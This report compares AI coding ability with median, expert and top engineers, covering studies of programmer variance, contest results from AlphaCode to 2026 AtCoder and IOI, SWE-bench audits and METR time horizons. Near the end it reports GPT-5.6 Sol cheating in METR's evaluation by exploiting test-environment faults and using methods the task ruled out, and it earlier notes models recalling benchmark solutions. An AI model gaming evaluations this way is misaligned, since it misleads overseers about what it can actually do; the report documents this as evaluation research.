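# AI programming ability compared with median, expert and top software engineers

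## The range of human programming ability, and how a machine is placed on it

Since 2021, AI systems built on large language models (programs that learn to produce text, including code, from very large collections of it) have gone from completing short fragments of code to writing whole programs. Human programmers vary considerably in skill, and AI has not advanced evenly through that range. By December 2026, AI systems are at the top in programming contests and on projects with exact specifications, but they do less well on work that needs judgement or knowledge of a particular organisation. Whether AI merely helps the best engineers or could replace them depends on what those engineers do that others don't, and on how that difference is measured.

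A codebase is all the source code behind a program or a company's software. Programmers usually change it through pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review and then merge or reject. Automated tests run the code and compare the result with the expected one, catching some errors before a person looks. A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files in a codebase, runs programs and tests, and corrects its work over many steps with little human input. The agent can use test results to find its mistakes, and researchers can use them to grade the agent easily. But tests only cover what somebody thought to check, so a change can pass every test and still be unreadable or solve the wrong problem.

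### Levels of engineer

In this report, a median developer is a working professional in the middle of the skill distribution, far more skilled than a student or an average member of the public. An expert developer is an experienced engineer who knows the field well and usually the codebase too. A top-tier engineer is one of the best at a leading technology or AI company, someone the company trusts to choose problems as well as solve them.

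These definitions mix how well people do their work with what kind of work they do, and companies base promotions largely on the kind of work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes how its own engineers progress in *When AI builds itself*. New engineers carry out tasks that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. With experience, they are given a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and design the approach themselves. The most senior engineers decide what the team should build next quarter.

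The file-storage company Dropbox publishes a career ladder with much the same shape. At the entry level, described in *IC1 Software Engineer*, an engineer executes defined tasks, helps with problems that have defined solutions, and goes to a manager when stuck. Two levels up, in *IC3 Reliability Engineer*, the engineer finds the right solution to ambiguous, open-ended problems without help. In *IC5 Staff Reliability Engineer*, the engineer also chooses what to do, over several years and several teams, and in *IC6 Principal Software Engineer* that choice extends to goals for the whole company. The upper levels differ from the lower ones in scope and ambiguity. A principal engineer may well be no quicker than a mid-level colleague at repairing the export button, so a job title is a poor guide to performance on a fixed task, which in turn is a poor guide to who could do the principal engineer's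 job.

### How much programmers differ

The most famous number about programmers, a 28 to 1 ratio in debugging time, comes from an experiment on whether people debug faster at a live terminal or by handing in jobs and waiting two hours for each result. In *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (1968), Sackman, Erikson and Grant had twelve professionals, with seven years' experience on average, each write and debug two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to find the path through a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6. On the maze program the ratio was 26 to 1. The researchers were mostly struck by the bad programmers, and recommended finding ways to weed out people who took five, ten or twenty times as long as a good colleague, though later writers often cite the study as evidence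 of brilliant ones.

The 28 to 1 ratio is misleading because it pools people at terminals with people using the two-hour queue, whose waiting time counted towards their hours. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, separated the two groups and got 14 to 1. Three of the twelve had also written in assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions, instead of the recommended higher-level language. Without them, the largest gap falls to 9.5 to 1. Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, had already pointed out that only eight of the twelve were familiar with the recommended language, and that one group had 4.6 times as much experience as the other with time-sharing, which meant working at terminals.

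A worse problem, even with clean data, is that the ratio of slowest to fastest tends to grow with the number of people in the sample, because a larger group is more likely to include someone slower. Prechelt instead split each group into a slower and a faster half and compared their median times, which amounts to dividing the 75th percentile of working times by the 25th. In his data on 614 people and 61 tasks, the typical programmer in the slower half took about twice as long as the typical one in the faster half. The ratio between the slowest and fastest quarters was usually 2 or 3, and rarely above 4. Most of his subjects were students with similar training, so working programmers may vary more, though a field study of 166 professionals that he cites also found a ratio of 1.9.

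More recent data on professionals agree fairly well. Jørgensen's *Characteristics and generative mechanisms of software development productivity distributions* analysed 21 programming tasks and found that the top half of developers were on average 2.44 times as productive as the bottom half. A developer at the 90th percentile was about four times as productive as one at the 10th. The distribution has a long upper tail, so a few developers are much faster than the rest.

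The existence of the "10x programmer" is disputed. McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, calls a tenfold difference between programmers of equal experience one of the most replicated results in the field, but according to an essay in *Communications of the ACM*, there is little reason to believe it. Much of the disagreement is about which programmers to compare. In one dataset, Third Bit's *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) finds a ratio of 17 between the slowest and fastest Java programmers, 3.7 between the 90th and 50th percentiles, and 2.55 between the 75th and 25th. The *Communications* essay also distinguishes output from value, since engineers said to be worth 300 times as much as others may understand the business rather than write 300 times as much useful code.

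The spread also depends on the task. In Prechelt's data it was widest for writing programs and narrow for code review, perhaps because a reviewer can call the job finished at almost any point. Jørgensen found that the spread is wider for complex work. Sixteen carefully selected professionals who built the same small web application, which took a week on average, varied almost as much as far more mixed groups did on simpler exercises. All these ratios leave out developers who fail the task, although an employer would surely care most about who can finish it. On one of Jørgensen's tasks, only 15 of 100 developers produced an acceptable solution, and those 15 hardly differed in speed.

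A programmer's rank also varies from task to task. Jørgensen attributes over a third of the variation in two of the datasets to the same developer doing better on one task and worse on another. *Assessing Practitioner Beliefs about Software Engineering* (2020) cites a similar finding by Nichols, that a developer who is productive on one task is not necessarily productive on the next. The median developer can therefore be a different person on each set of tasks, and a machine that beats the median on one set has beaten whoever ranked in the middle on that set.

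### Four ways of making the comparison

A shared contest is the cleanest way to compare a machine with people. Everyone gets the same problems and the same time limit, and the outcome is a rank, or a rating computed from results against other competitors. One good result can still mislead. The chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but that did not make it the stronger player overall. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), by AI Impacts, a research project on the course of AI progress, gives 2006 as the date when a program's rating passed the best human rating. Programming contests also leave out most of an engineer's job. The problems are short and self-contained, automated tests check the solutions, and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards. The competitors are also people who like contests, and many excellent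 engineers never enter one.

Researchers can also give the same tasks to a machine and to some people and compare success rates. The human baseline is usually the weak point. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that was for years the standard test of image recognition. Its "untrained human" level comes from five people, staff and friends, who scored between 74% and 89% with no set time limit. Its "trained human" is the better of two annotators. Nobody knows what a gifted person would score after years of practice, because nobody practises labelling pictures for years. Many people do practise programming, but the baseline needs just as much care, because a capable professional who is new to a codebase is a much lower bar than the person who wrote it.

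Task length provides a scale that doesn't depend on any one test. Researchers time skilled people on many tasks, then find the task length at which the machine succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. This length is called the machine's time horizon. Longer tasks aren't always harder, however. A machine may easily complete a day's worth of tedious steps but fail at a ten-minute decision about what to build. The time horizon also depends on which people are timed. If one professional works four times as fast as another, a task that takes the slower one eight hours takes the faster one only two. Most employers would also want a success rate higher than 50%.

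Finally, one can ask whether an employer would rather keep the AI or its human engineers. The AI Futures Project defines its Automated Coder milestone as AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This choice reflects everything that tests omit, including reliability and knowledge of the organisation, but it also reflects price and speed. An employer might prefer thousands of cheap copies of a mediocre AI to better engineers, so the comparison measures value, and skill only indirectly. Companies also rarely have to give up all of one or all of the other, so the evidence is mostly managers' answers to a hypothetical question, which is weaker than evidence from their actual decisions.

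### How long the crossing takes

Distinguishing between levels of human ability would be of little use if machines passed through the whole range in a few months. There is a well-known argument that they will. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky holds that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein looks large only to humans, and is tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to a human. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* sets out the reasoning. Human brains are nearly identical compared with those of other animals, let alone with other possible minds, so it should take little engineering effort to get from a mediocre mind to an excellent one, and AI should cover the distance quickly.

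AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to get from beginner level, in 1957, to a rating above any human's, in 2006. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years, from some point before 1987 to 2017. On ImageNet, programs went from the untrained to the trained human level in three years, from 2012 to 2015. The early dates for chess and Go are uncertain, because the 1957 chess rating comes from a chart that gives no source, and early Go programs had no ratings because they did not play in tournaments. Even if either date were wrong by ten years, crossing the human range would still have taken decades in both games.

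The human level at which the comparison starts matters more. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) notes that Go programs went in about six months from never having beaten a professional in a fair game to beating the champion Lee Sedol. The programs had taken decades to reach and then pass amateur players, but they overtook professionals with almost no warning.

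Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, explains why the similarity of human brains need not mean that AI will cross the human range quickly. She compares people to rocket cars of the same design, some of which barely move because a fuel tank is broken. Repairing a slow car takes an afternoon, but that doesn't help someone building a first car from scratch who has yet to match the slowest, because the broken cars already contain nearly all the design work. If harmful mutations explain much of the variation in human intelligence, that variation likewise reveals little about how hard it is to build a better mind. *How Broad Is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* goes further and argues that on many tasks the median practitioner is closer to a complete beginner than to the best.

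Grace's argument undermines the inference that AI will cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar, but it does not establish that the crossing will be slow. AI Impacts concedes that its best evidence comes from board games, which may be unusual. ImageNet is arguably a closer precedent for programming, since the systems that crossed the human range there learned from large amounts of human-labelled data, as language models learn from human-written code. However, its human baseline is the weakest of these cases. Based on these precedents, one could reasonably forecast that AI will take three years or thirty to cross the human range in programming.

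### Several places at once

Everyone in that dispute pictures machines advancing along a single scale of ability. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* describes the assumption that minds can be ranked in order, with humans as the benchmark. This assumption fits programming badly. Slate Star Codex gives the example of self-driving cars, which had better reflexes than any human driver but coped worse with ice or a stray animal. Averaging these abilities would place the car somewhere among human drivers, though no human has that mix of strengths and weaknesses.

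Anthropic's account of its own models shows the same pattern. The company gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. By April 2026 its Claude Mythos Preview model was making the code about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Many of the staff rated the model's code roughly level with their own in how easily other engineers could read and build on it. Anthropic reported that large gaps remained in the model's ability to choose which goals to pursue. In the same few months, then, one system was far above a skilled researcher at one job, about level with a strong engineer at another and below a senior engineer at a third. Companies set coding puzzles in job interviews because a person's strength in one of these areas is at least some evidence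 of strength in the others, but that evidence is much weaker for a machine.

Because of this unevenness, AI can substitute for one engineer and complement another in the same office. An agent that repairs the export button substitutes for the junior engineer who would have done the job. It complements the senior engineer who decides what to repair and build, making that engineer's work more valuable because each decision is carried out sooner and at less cost. Anthropic expects people who spend most of their time setting direction to steer far more work than before. It also expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as the machine writes it. That would be a strong reason to automate review as well.

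So an engineer's position depends less on the AI's average quality than on whether the AI still does some necessary part of the work badly. Even if it does, the number of jobs also depends on how much software is worth building. If AI lets each engineer do three times as much, a company with a long list of software worth building may hire more engineers, and one with a short list may keep a third of its engineers.

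## 2021 to 2026: programming contests, from the middle of the field to the top

Contests give the longest dated record of AI against human programmers, but the first widely used test of AI coding, HumanEval, had no human entrants. *A Survey on Evaluating Large Language Models in Code Generation Tasks* (2024) describes it as 164 small Python tasks, each with a written description and some tests. A model's pass@1 score is the share of tasks for which a single program passes every test, and its pass@100 score is the share for which at least one of 100 programs does. According to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023), Codex, the 2021 OpenAI model that powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot, scored 29% at pass@1 and 72% at pass@100.

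Codex could often write a correct program but could not identify which of its programs was correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) found that submitting the program Codex gave the highest average probability helped considerably. The HumanEval tests also missed some wrong programs. In *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), Li, Choi and colleagues checked by hand 50 accepted HumanEval solutions from one of their models and found that 30% were wrong.

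### AlphaCode and the method of many attempts

Codeforces is a website with weekly programming contests and more than 500,000 active users. Entrants in a typical contest get five to ten problems and about three hours. A server runs each submitted program on hidden tests, and entrants lose points for wrong or slow submissions. One problem of medium difficulty, called Backspace, gives two strings of letters. Entrants must write a program that checks whether someone typing the first string, but pressing backspace in place of some letters, could end up with the second. From "ababa" one can get "ba" but not "bb". The strings can be 100,000 letters long, so trying every combination would take too long. A fast program works backwards from the ends of both strings. If the last letters match, it moves past both; otherwise it drops two letters from the first string, the one that backspace replaced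 and the one before it. The program needs only about 25 lines, and most of the difficulty is in spotting this method.

AlphaCode, built by the AI company DeepMind, solved Backspace and many problems like it by writing a huge number of programs and discarding nearly all of them. DeepMind trained a language model on public code and then on past contest problems. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++, with random hints about topic and difficulty to make them more varied. The system ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99%. Thousands could remain, many of them different versions of the same algorithm. A second model generated more test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, up to a limit of ten, starting with the largest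 group because correct programs all behave alike, while wrong ones can fail in many ways.

If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts has a 1% chance of success with ten attempts and a 63% chance with a thousand. More attempts help only if the system can pick out a correct one, which is why AlphaCode needed the filter.

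Li and colleagues simulated AlphaCode's entry in ten recent Codeforces contests, each with over 5,000 participants. On average it ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the middle of the field.

### What a rating means

Li and colleagues also estimated AlphaCode's Codeforces rating at 1238. Codeforces ratings work much like the Elo ratings used in chess. If competitors A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, A's expected score against B is

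$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In a contest with many entrants, the expected score is the probability that A finishes above B. If their ratings are equal, it is 0.5. If A leads by 400 points, the exponent is −1 and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, so B finishes ahead in about one contest in eleven. To rate an AI system, researchers work out where it would have finished in past contests, then find the rating that makes those finishes most likely given the human entrants' ratings.

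A rating only compares competitors with one another, so its percentile depends on which competitors are counted. AlphaCode's rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of users who had entered a contest in the previous six months, even though it usually finished in the lower half. Li and colleagues suspect this is because stronger users enter contests more often. OpenAI later placed a slightly higher rating, 1258, at the 62nd percentile. Percentiles from different papers are therefore only roughly comparable, and none of them shows how a model compares with the median developer.

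### Reinforcement learning, and the climb from o1 to o3

AlphaCode 2, from 2023, kept AlphaCode's mass sampling but used better models and a better way of choosing submissions. It solved nearly twice as many problems as AlphaCode and reached the 85th percentile on Codeforces, according to OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). OpenAI's gains came mostly from reinforcement learning, which trained models to reason at length before answering.

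Contest problems suit reinforcement learning because a computer can grade the answers. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, describe the procedure they used at the chip company NVIDIA. The model makes 16 attempts at a problem. A computer compiles and runs each program, and gives it a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less. Training then makes attempts like the successful ones more likely and attempts like the failures less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem, so most of its improvement comes from problems it solves only some of the time. An attempt can run to about 255,000 tokens (word fragments) but receives only a single pass or fail, which gives little indication of which step went wrong.

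In NVIDIA's small model, reinforcement learning added less than two percentage points to the score on a set of olympiad problems, whereas imitating the written reasoning of a stronger model had added 25. But a company building the strongest model has no stronger one to imitate. OpenAI measured its models on the same set of Codeforces contests:

| OpenAI system | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
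| GPT-4o, without training to reason at length | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, with extra training on code | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with hand-designed selection | 2214 | 98th |
| o3, early version | 2724 | 99.8th |

Selecting which programs to submit added 407 rating points to o1-ioi, enough for the full system to finish above the bare model about nine times in ten. For o3, OpenAI dropped the hand-designed selection procedure, but o3 still made 1,162 attempts at each problem and ranked them by a learned score. On one problem, only six of those attempts were correct. Ten picked at random would have included a correct one about 5% of the time, yet the first program o3 submitted was correct. During training, o3 also learned to write a slow but simple program and check its fast one against it.

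The test used twelve contests from the top division, all held after o3's training data ended. OpenAI allowed o3 ten submissions against the full set of tests, a slight advantage over people, who see only preliminary results during a contest. But for each problem o3 solved, OpenAI gave it the median score of the people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, and o3's real speed would have earned more. By this measure, o3 was among the top 200 active competitors in the world, though the very best people remained well ahead.

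### 2025: close to the best

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual contest for school students. Contestants work alone on six problems, five hours a day for two days, and may submit up to 50 programs per problem, with partial credit for partial solutions. In 2024 o1-ioi took part under the same time and submission limits and scored 213 out of 600, in the 49th percentile. With 10,000 submissions per problem it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold, because it was already writing good enough programs but could not identify which ones to submit. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system finished behind only five of the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026).

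In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer for five hours. At the World Finals in September 2025, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems. The best human team solved eleven and Google's system solved ten, according to *이젠 AI 가성비 전쟁?* by the Korean journalist 안혜민 (An Hye-min). Both AI systems solved a problem that no human team solved. OpenAI used several general reasoning models together. GPT-5 solved eleven problems, and an experimental model solved the remaining one on its ninth submission.

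People still won the 2025 World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest platform. The finals have an algorithm division, where answers are right or wrong, and a heuristic division, where competitors get as close as they can to a perfect answer that nobody can find in the time allowed. An OpenAI model led for much of the ten-hour heuristic contest before the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, overtook it. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), OpenAI's models were not yet good enough to enter the algorithm division.

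In December 2025, ALE-Agent, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, became the first AI system to win a regular AtCoder heuristic contest. It beat 804 people in four hours, using about $1,300 worth of calls to OpenAI and Google models. But its rating over several contests was equivalent to only 66th place, and in earlier contests it had finished between 8th and 53rd, according to *ИИ впервые победил всех людей-программистов на престижном международном соревновании* (2026), from the Russian outlet CNews.

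### 2026: ahead of the best

The 2026 AtCoder finals were much less close. The organisers chose a heuristic problem meant to favour people. Competitors had to arrange mirrors, splitters and absorbers on a 20-by-20 grid to produce 100 different levels of brightness, with at most 200 changes to the arrangement. A human competitor briefly took the lead on the second day, but OpenAI's system finished close to the maximum score and scored about seven times as much as the best person, according to An Hye-min. Psyho guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match it.

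In the seven-hour algorithm contest, OpenAI's system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points. The best of the twelve human finalists scored 4,300, and no finalist solved problem C or E. The system took about three hours to solve problem D and nearly six hours to solve E, after five wrong submissions. Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC champion who works at OpenAI, said that six months earlier the company's system could not have solved most of these problems.

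Xu Qiwen of China had the highest score, 498.27, among nearly 400 contestants at the IOI in August 2026, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 on the same problems. NVIDIA ran it during the contest, before the problems were public, with the same time and submission limits and no internet access. The run was unofficial, and the IOI did not supervise it. NVIDIA later ran a more general version of the system five times and scored between 495 and 546, so the lowest score was within four points of Xu's.

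There is no ICPC result for 2026 yet. Zawya's *Dubai to host landmark 50th anniversary edition of the ICPC* gave the World Finals dates as 15 to 20 November 2026, but the ICPC website now lists the event for April 2027. In the other two contests, AI has outscored every human competitor, by a large margin at AtCoder.

### What first place is worth

The AtCoder result is the strongest evidence, because AtCoder's finalists are among the best contest programmers of any age. The IOI is limited to school students and the ICPC to university students, so their champions are somewhat easier to beat.

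People and machines had the same time but very different resources. NVIDIA used up to 760 of its processors at once, and Ficek and colleagues say their result should not be read as a comparison at equal resources. The hardware matters a great deal to an employer comparing costs, but not to someone asking only whether a machine can solve such problems. ALE-Agent's cost of $1,300 suggests that strong results need not be extremely expensive. Time limits also favour whoever can work in parallel. If Psyho is right that people could match the winning heuristic score in a few more days, part of the machine's lead in that contest came from speed.

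The contest's automatic judge helps machines too. NVIDIA's system submits ten programs per round for five rounds, using the points earned on each part of the problem to write the next batch. On the 2025 IOI problems, the large model that NVIDIA tested before the live contest averaged 304 points with one attempt per problem and 502 with the full procedure, against a gold threshold of 438. On the 2025 ICPC problems, where the judge only accepts or rejects programs, the same procedure raised the average from 9.0 problems solved to 9.6 and then stopped helping. Engineers at work rarely have a judge that can check their code against known correct answers, and even more rarely one that awards partial marks.

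Some critics doubted that the models were reasoning well. In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had olympiad medallists analyse models' attempts at contest problems. Without outside tools, the best model at the time solved 53% of the medium problems and none of the hard ones at the first attempt. Zheng and colleagues argued that models did well on problems that mainly needed careful coding and badly on those that needed a subtle idea. By 2026 the model GLM 5.2 was solving 84% of the LiveCodeBench Pro problems that Ficek and colleagues gave it, again at the first attempt, but that figure doesn't separate hard problems from easy ones. The AtCoder algorithm final is stronger evidence against the criticism. OpenAI's system solved every problem in it, and Psyho describes those problems as very heavy on thinking and fairly easy to code, which is the kind the models of 2025 were said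 to be weak at. However, the system used hours of computation, so the criticism may still hold for single quick attempts.

Contest puzzles are not much like an engineer's job. In Backspace, somebody has already decided what the program should do and described it exactly. Heuristic contests are closer to some real work, such as planning production or deliveries, but they also give contestants a precise score to maximise.

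OpenAI's own figures show only a loose connection between skill at programming contests and skill at practical software work. From o1-preview to o1, the Codeforces rating rose by 415 points, enough for o1 to finish ahead of o1-preview about 92% of the time. The success rate on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 multi-file coding projects, rose by only three percentage points, to 64%. From o1 to o3, however, the contest rating jumped and the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, also rose by almost 23 percentage points.

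## 2023 to 2026: repairing real software, and measuring AI by the length of its tasks

Unlike contest entrants, who write each program from scratch, professional programmers spend much of their time changing existing software, often written by someone else. In 2023 researchers turned real repairs to such software into an AI test called SWE-bench. SWE-bench Verified, on which o3 did so much better than o1, is a cleaned-up part of it.

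### How SWE-bench works

Many developers keep open-source software, whose code anyone can read, on the website GitHub. A user who finds a fault describes it in an "issue", and a developer submits a repair as a "pull request". *SWE-bench* (2023) turned 2,294 pairs of issues and pull requests, from 12 popular Python projects, into problems. A model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the repair, and has to fix the fault itself.

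In one problem, the web framework Django accepts usernames that end in an invisible line break. The developers' repair replaces one symbol in each of two lines. Most of the work is finding those lines in a large codebase and knowing why the old symbol allows the line break.

The model gets credit only if its repaired code passes a full set of tests that it never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the fault is fixed. Others already pass and should keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else.

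Claude 2, the best model in the 2023 paper, solved 1.96% of the problems. Some of the problems were unfair, so OpenAI paid engineers to review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers for each, and kept 500. It released these as a new benchmark in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). By February 2026 the best score on the 500 was 80.9%.

A model's score depends partly on the software that lets it open files and run commands. Epoch AI, a research group, reports in *SWE-bench Verified* that models did significantly better in February 2026 after it upgraded that software and changed the limits on how much text models could process. The benchmark also has no human score. Someone once solved each problem, but that person often already knew the project. Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, describe the problems as mostly simple bug fixes in familiar open-source codebases. A high score therefore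 shows that AI can do a common part of a median developer's job, but not how many developers would do it better.

### Why OpenAI abandoned the benchmark

The best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports that engineers examined 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

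The most common flaw was a test that required a detail the issue didn't mention. In a problem from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests require a function named `get_annotation`. That name isn't in the issue, so a correct repair that names the function anything else will fail. Other tests checked for extra features. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one fault, but the original pull request repaired three, and the tests check all three.

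About 82 of the benchmark's problems, or 16%, are flawed. If nobody could solve them without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer who lacked it would score about 84%. The best models had already reached 81%.

Some models had been trained on the problems and their solutions, which are public. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and each could reproduce the original repair or exact wording from the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one, its written reasoning used information from Django's release notes about a setting that the tests required but the problem description did not mention. A further rise in the score could therefore reflect better engineering or better recall. The earlier rise from 2% to 75% is harder to dismiss as recall, because the 2023 models had also been trained on public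 code.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, instead. It has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI audited this benchmark too. Its report, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80% must pass at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of those tasks have tests so lax that an incomplete repair passes.

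### Measuring tasks in human time

A benchmark like this is informative for a couple of years at most, and its percentages can't be compared with those of the next one. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed the time horizon, a measure meant to outlast any single set of problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is based on 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take people a few seconds. Repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Working out from examples how to convert data between two formats, and writing a program to do it, takes 56 minutes. Making a program that simulates share trading run 30 times as fast takes an engineer eight hours.

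METR first measures how long the tasks take people. It hires professionals, gives them the same instructions and computer environment as the AI, records their screens, and pays bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average is. If nobody succeeds, or nobody tries, a researcher estimates the length.

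Next, an AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to predict the agent's chance of success $p$ from the logarithm of the task's length $t$:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

The values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that best match the agent's results. When $t = h$, the exponent is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms, doubling a task's length from one minute to two has the same effect as doubling it from one hour to two. Similar tasks count for less, so that a large family of them doesn't dominate the result.

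The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time people need for the tasks. Agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then a little over two hours. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Making many attempts, which helped so much in contests, would help only on the tasks with mixed results.

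### From 50% to 99%

Rearranging the formula gives the task length at which an agent succeeds with any chosen probability $p$:

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

An imaginary agent succeeds on 50% of 16-hour tasks and 80% of three-hour tasks. For $p = 0.8$ the bracket is 1/4, so $3 = 16 \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$, which gives $1/\beta \approx 1.21$. For 90% success the bracket is 1/9, and the task length is a little over an hour. For 99% success the bracket is 1/99, and the task length is $16 \times (1/99)^{1.21}$ hours, or about four minutes.

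The four-minute figure extrapolates far beyond what the data can support. The 99% horizon would be ten minutes if the agent's 80% horizon were four hours instead of three, and one minute if it were two hours. The uncertainty in an 80% horizon is easily that large. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, more than it has in total. The share of faulty tasks would also have to be far below 1%. If 2% were impossible, no agent could reach 99%, and every model's 99% horizon would come out as zero.

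METR also publishes 80% horizons. In the original paper, they were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons and doubled at about the same rate. So AI was becoming more reliable at tasks of any given length, but the ratio between the two horizons stayed about the same. METR says in the same note that some tasks aren't worth automating below 98% success, particularly where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. An engineer who has to check everything also loses some of the time the agent saves.

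### From two seconds to half a day

In March 2025 METR reported that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to just under an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025.

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task collection, with 228 tasks. It had added 73, removed 15 and revised 53, and it now had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. METR re-estimated the horizons of some earlier models:

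| Model | 50% horizon, version 1.0 | 50% horizon, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes |

The estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, so the trend became steeper. On the new tasks, the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. Doubling every 131 days is a sevenfold increase per year, while doubling every seven months is a little more than threefold. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ somewhat in difficulty from the old ones, so part of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. But both versions give a doubling time shorter than seven months for this period, so the speed-up is probably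 real.

METR first estimated the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 14.5 hours, then found a mistake in its calculation. The fitting procedure had penalized steep curves, and for a strong model, a curve that is too shallow crosses the 50% success line at too long a task length. Without the penalty, the estimate was 11 hours 59 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

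In the latest measurement, a June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same way. The model sometimes exploited faults in the test environment and sometimes used methods that the task ruled out. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40. Excluding those attempts gives 71 hours, and counting them as successes gives more than 270. METR considers none of these numbers robust. Based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it thought the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

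METR seems to have published no horizon since. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* still listed the newer leading models as unmeasured in October 2026. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) used METR's data that month and found that horizons had doubled every 129 days since 2023, but its trend ends with the models METR had managed to measure. The horizons of the strongest models at the end of 2026 are therefore unknown.

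### Too few long tasks

METR ran short of long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people an estimated 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30. METR has measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the other lengths are estimates. In a February progress report, METR (2026) already described the collection as nearly saturated.

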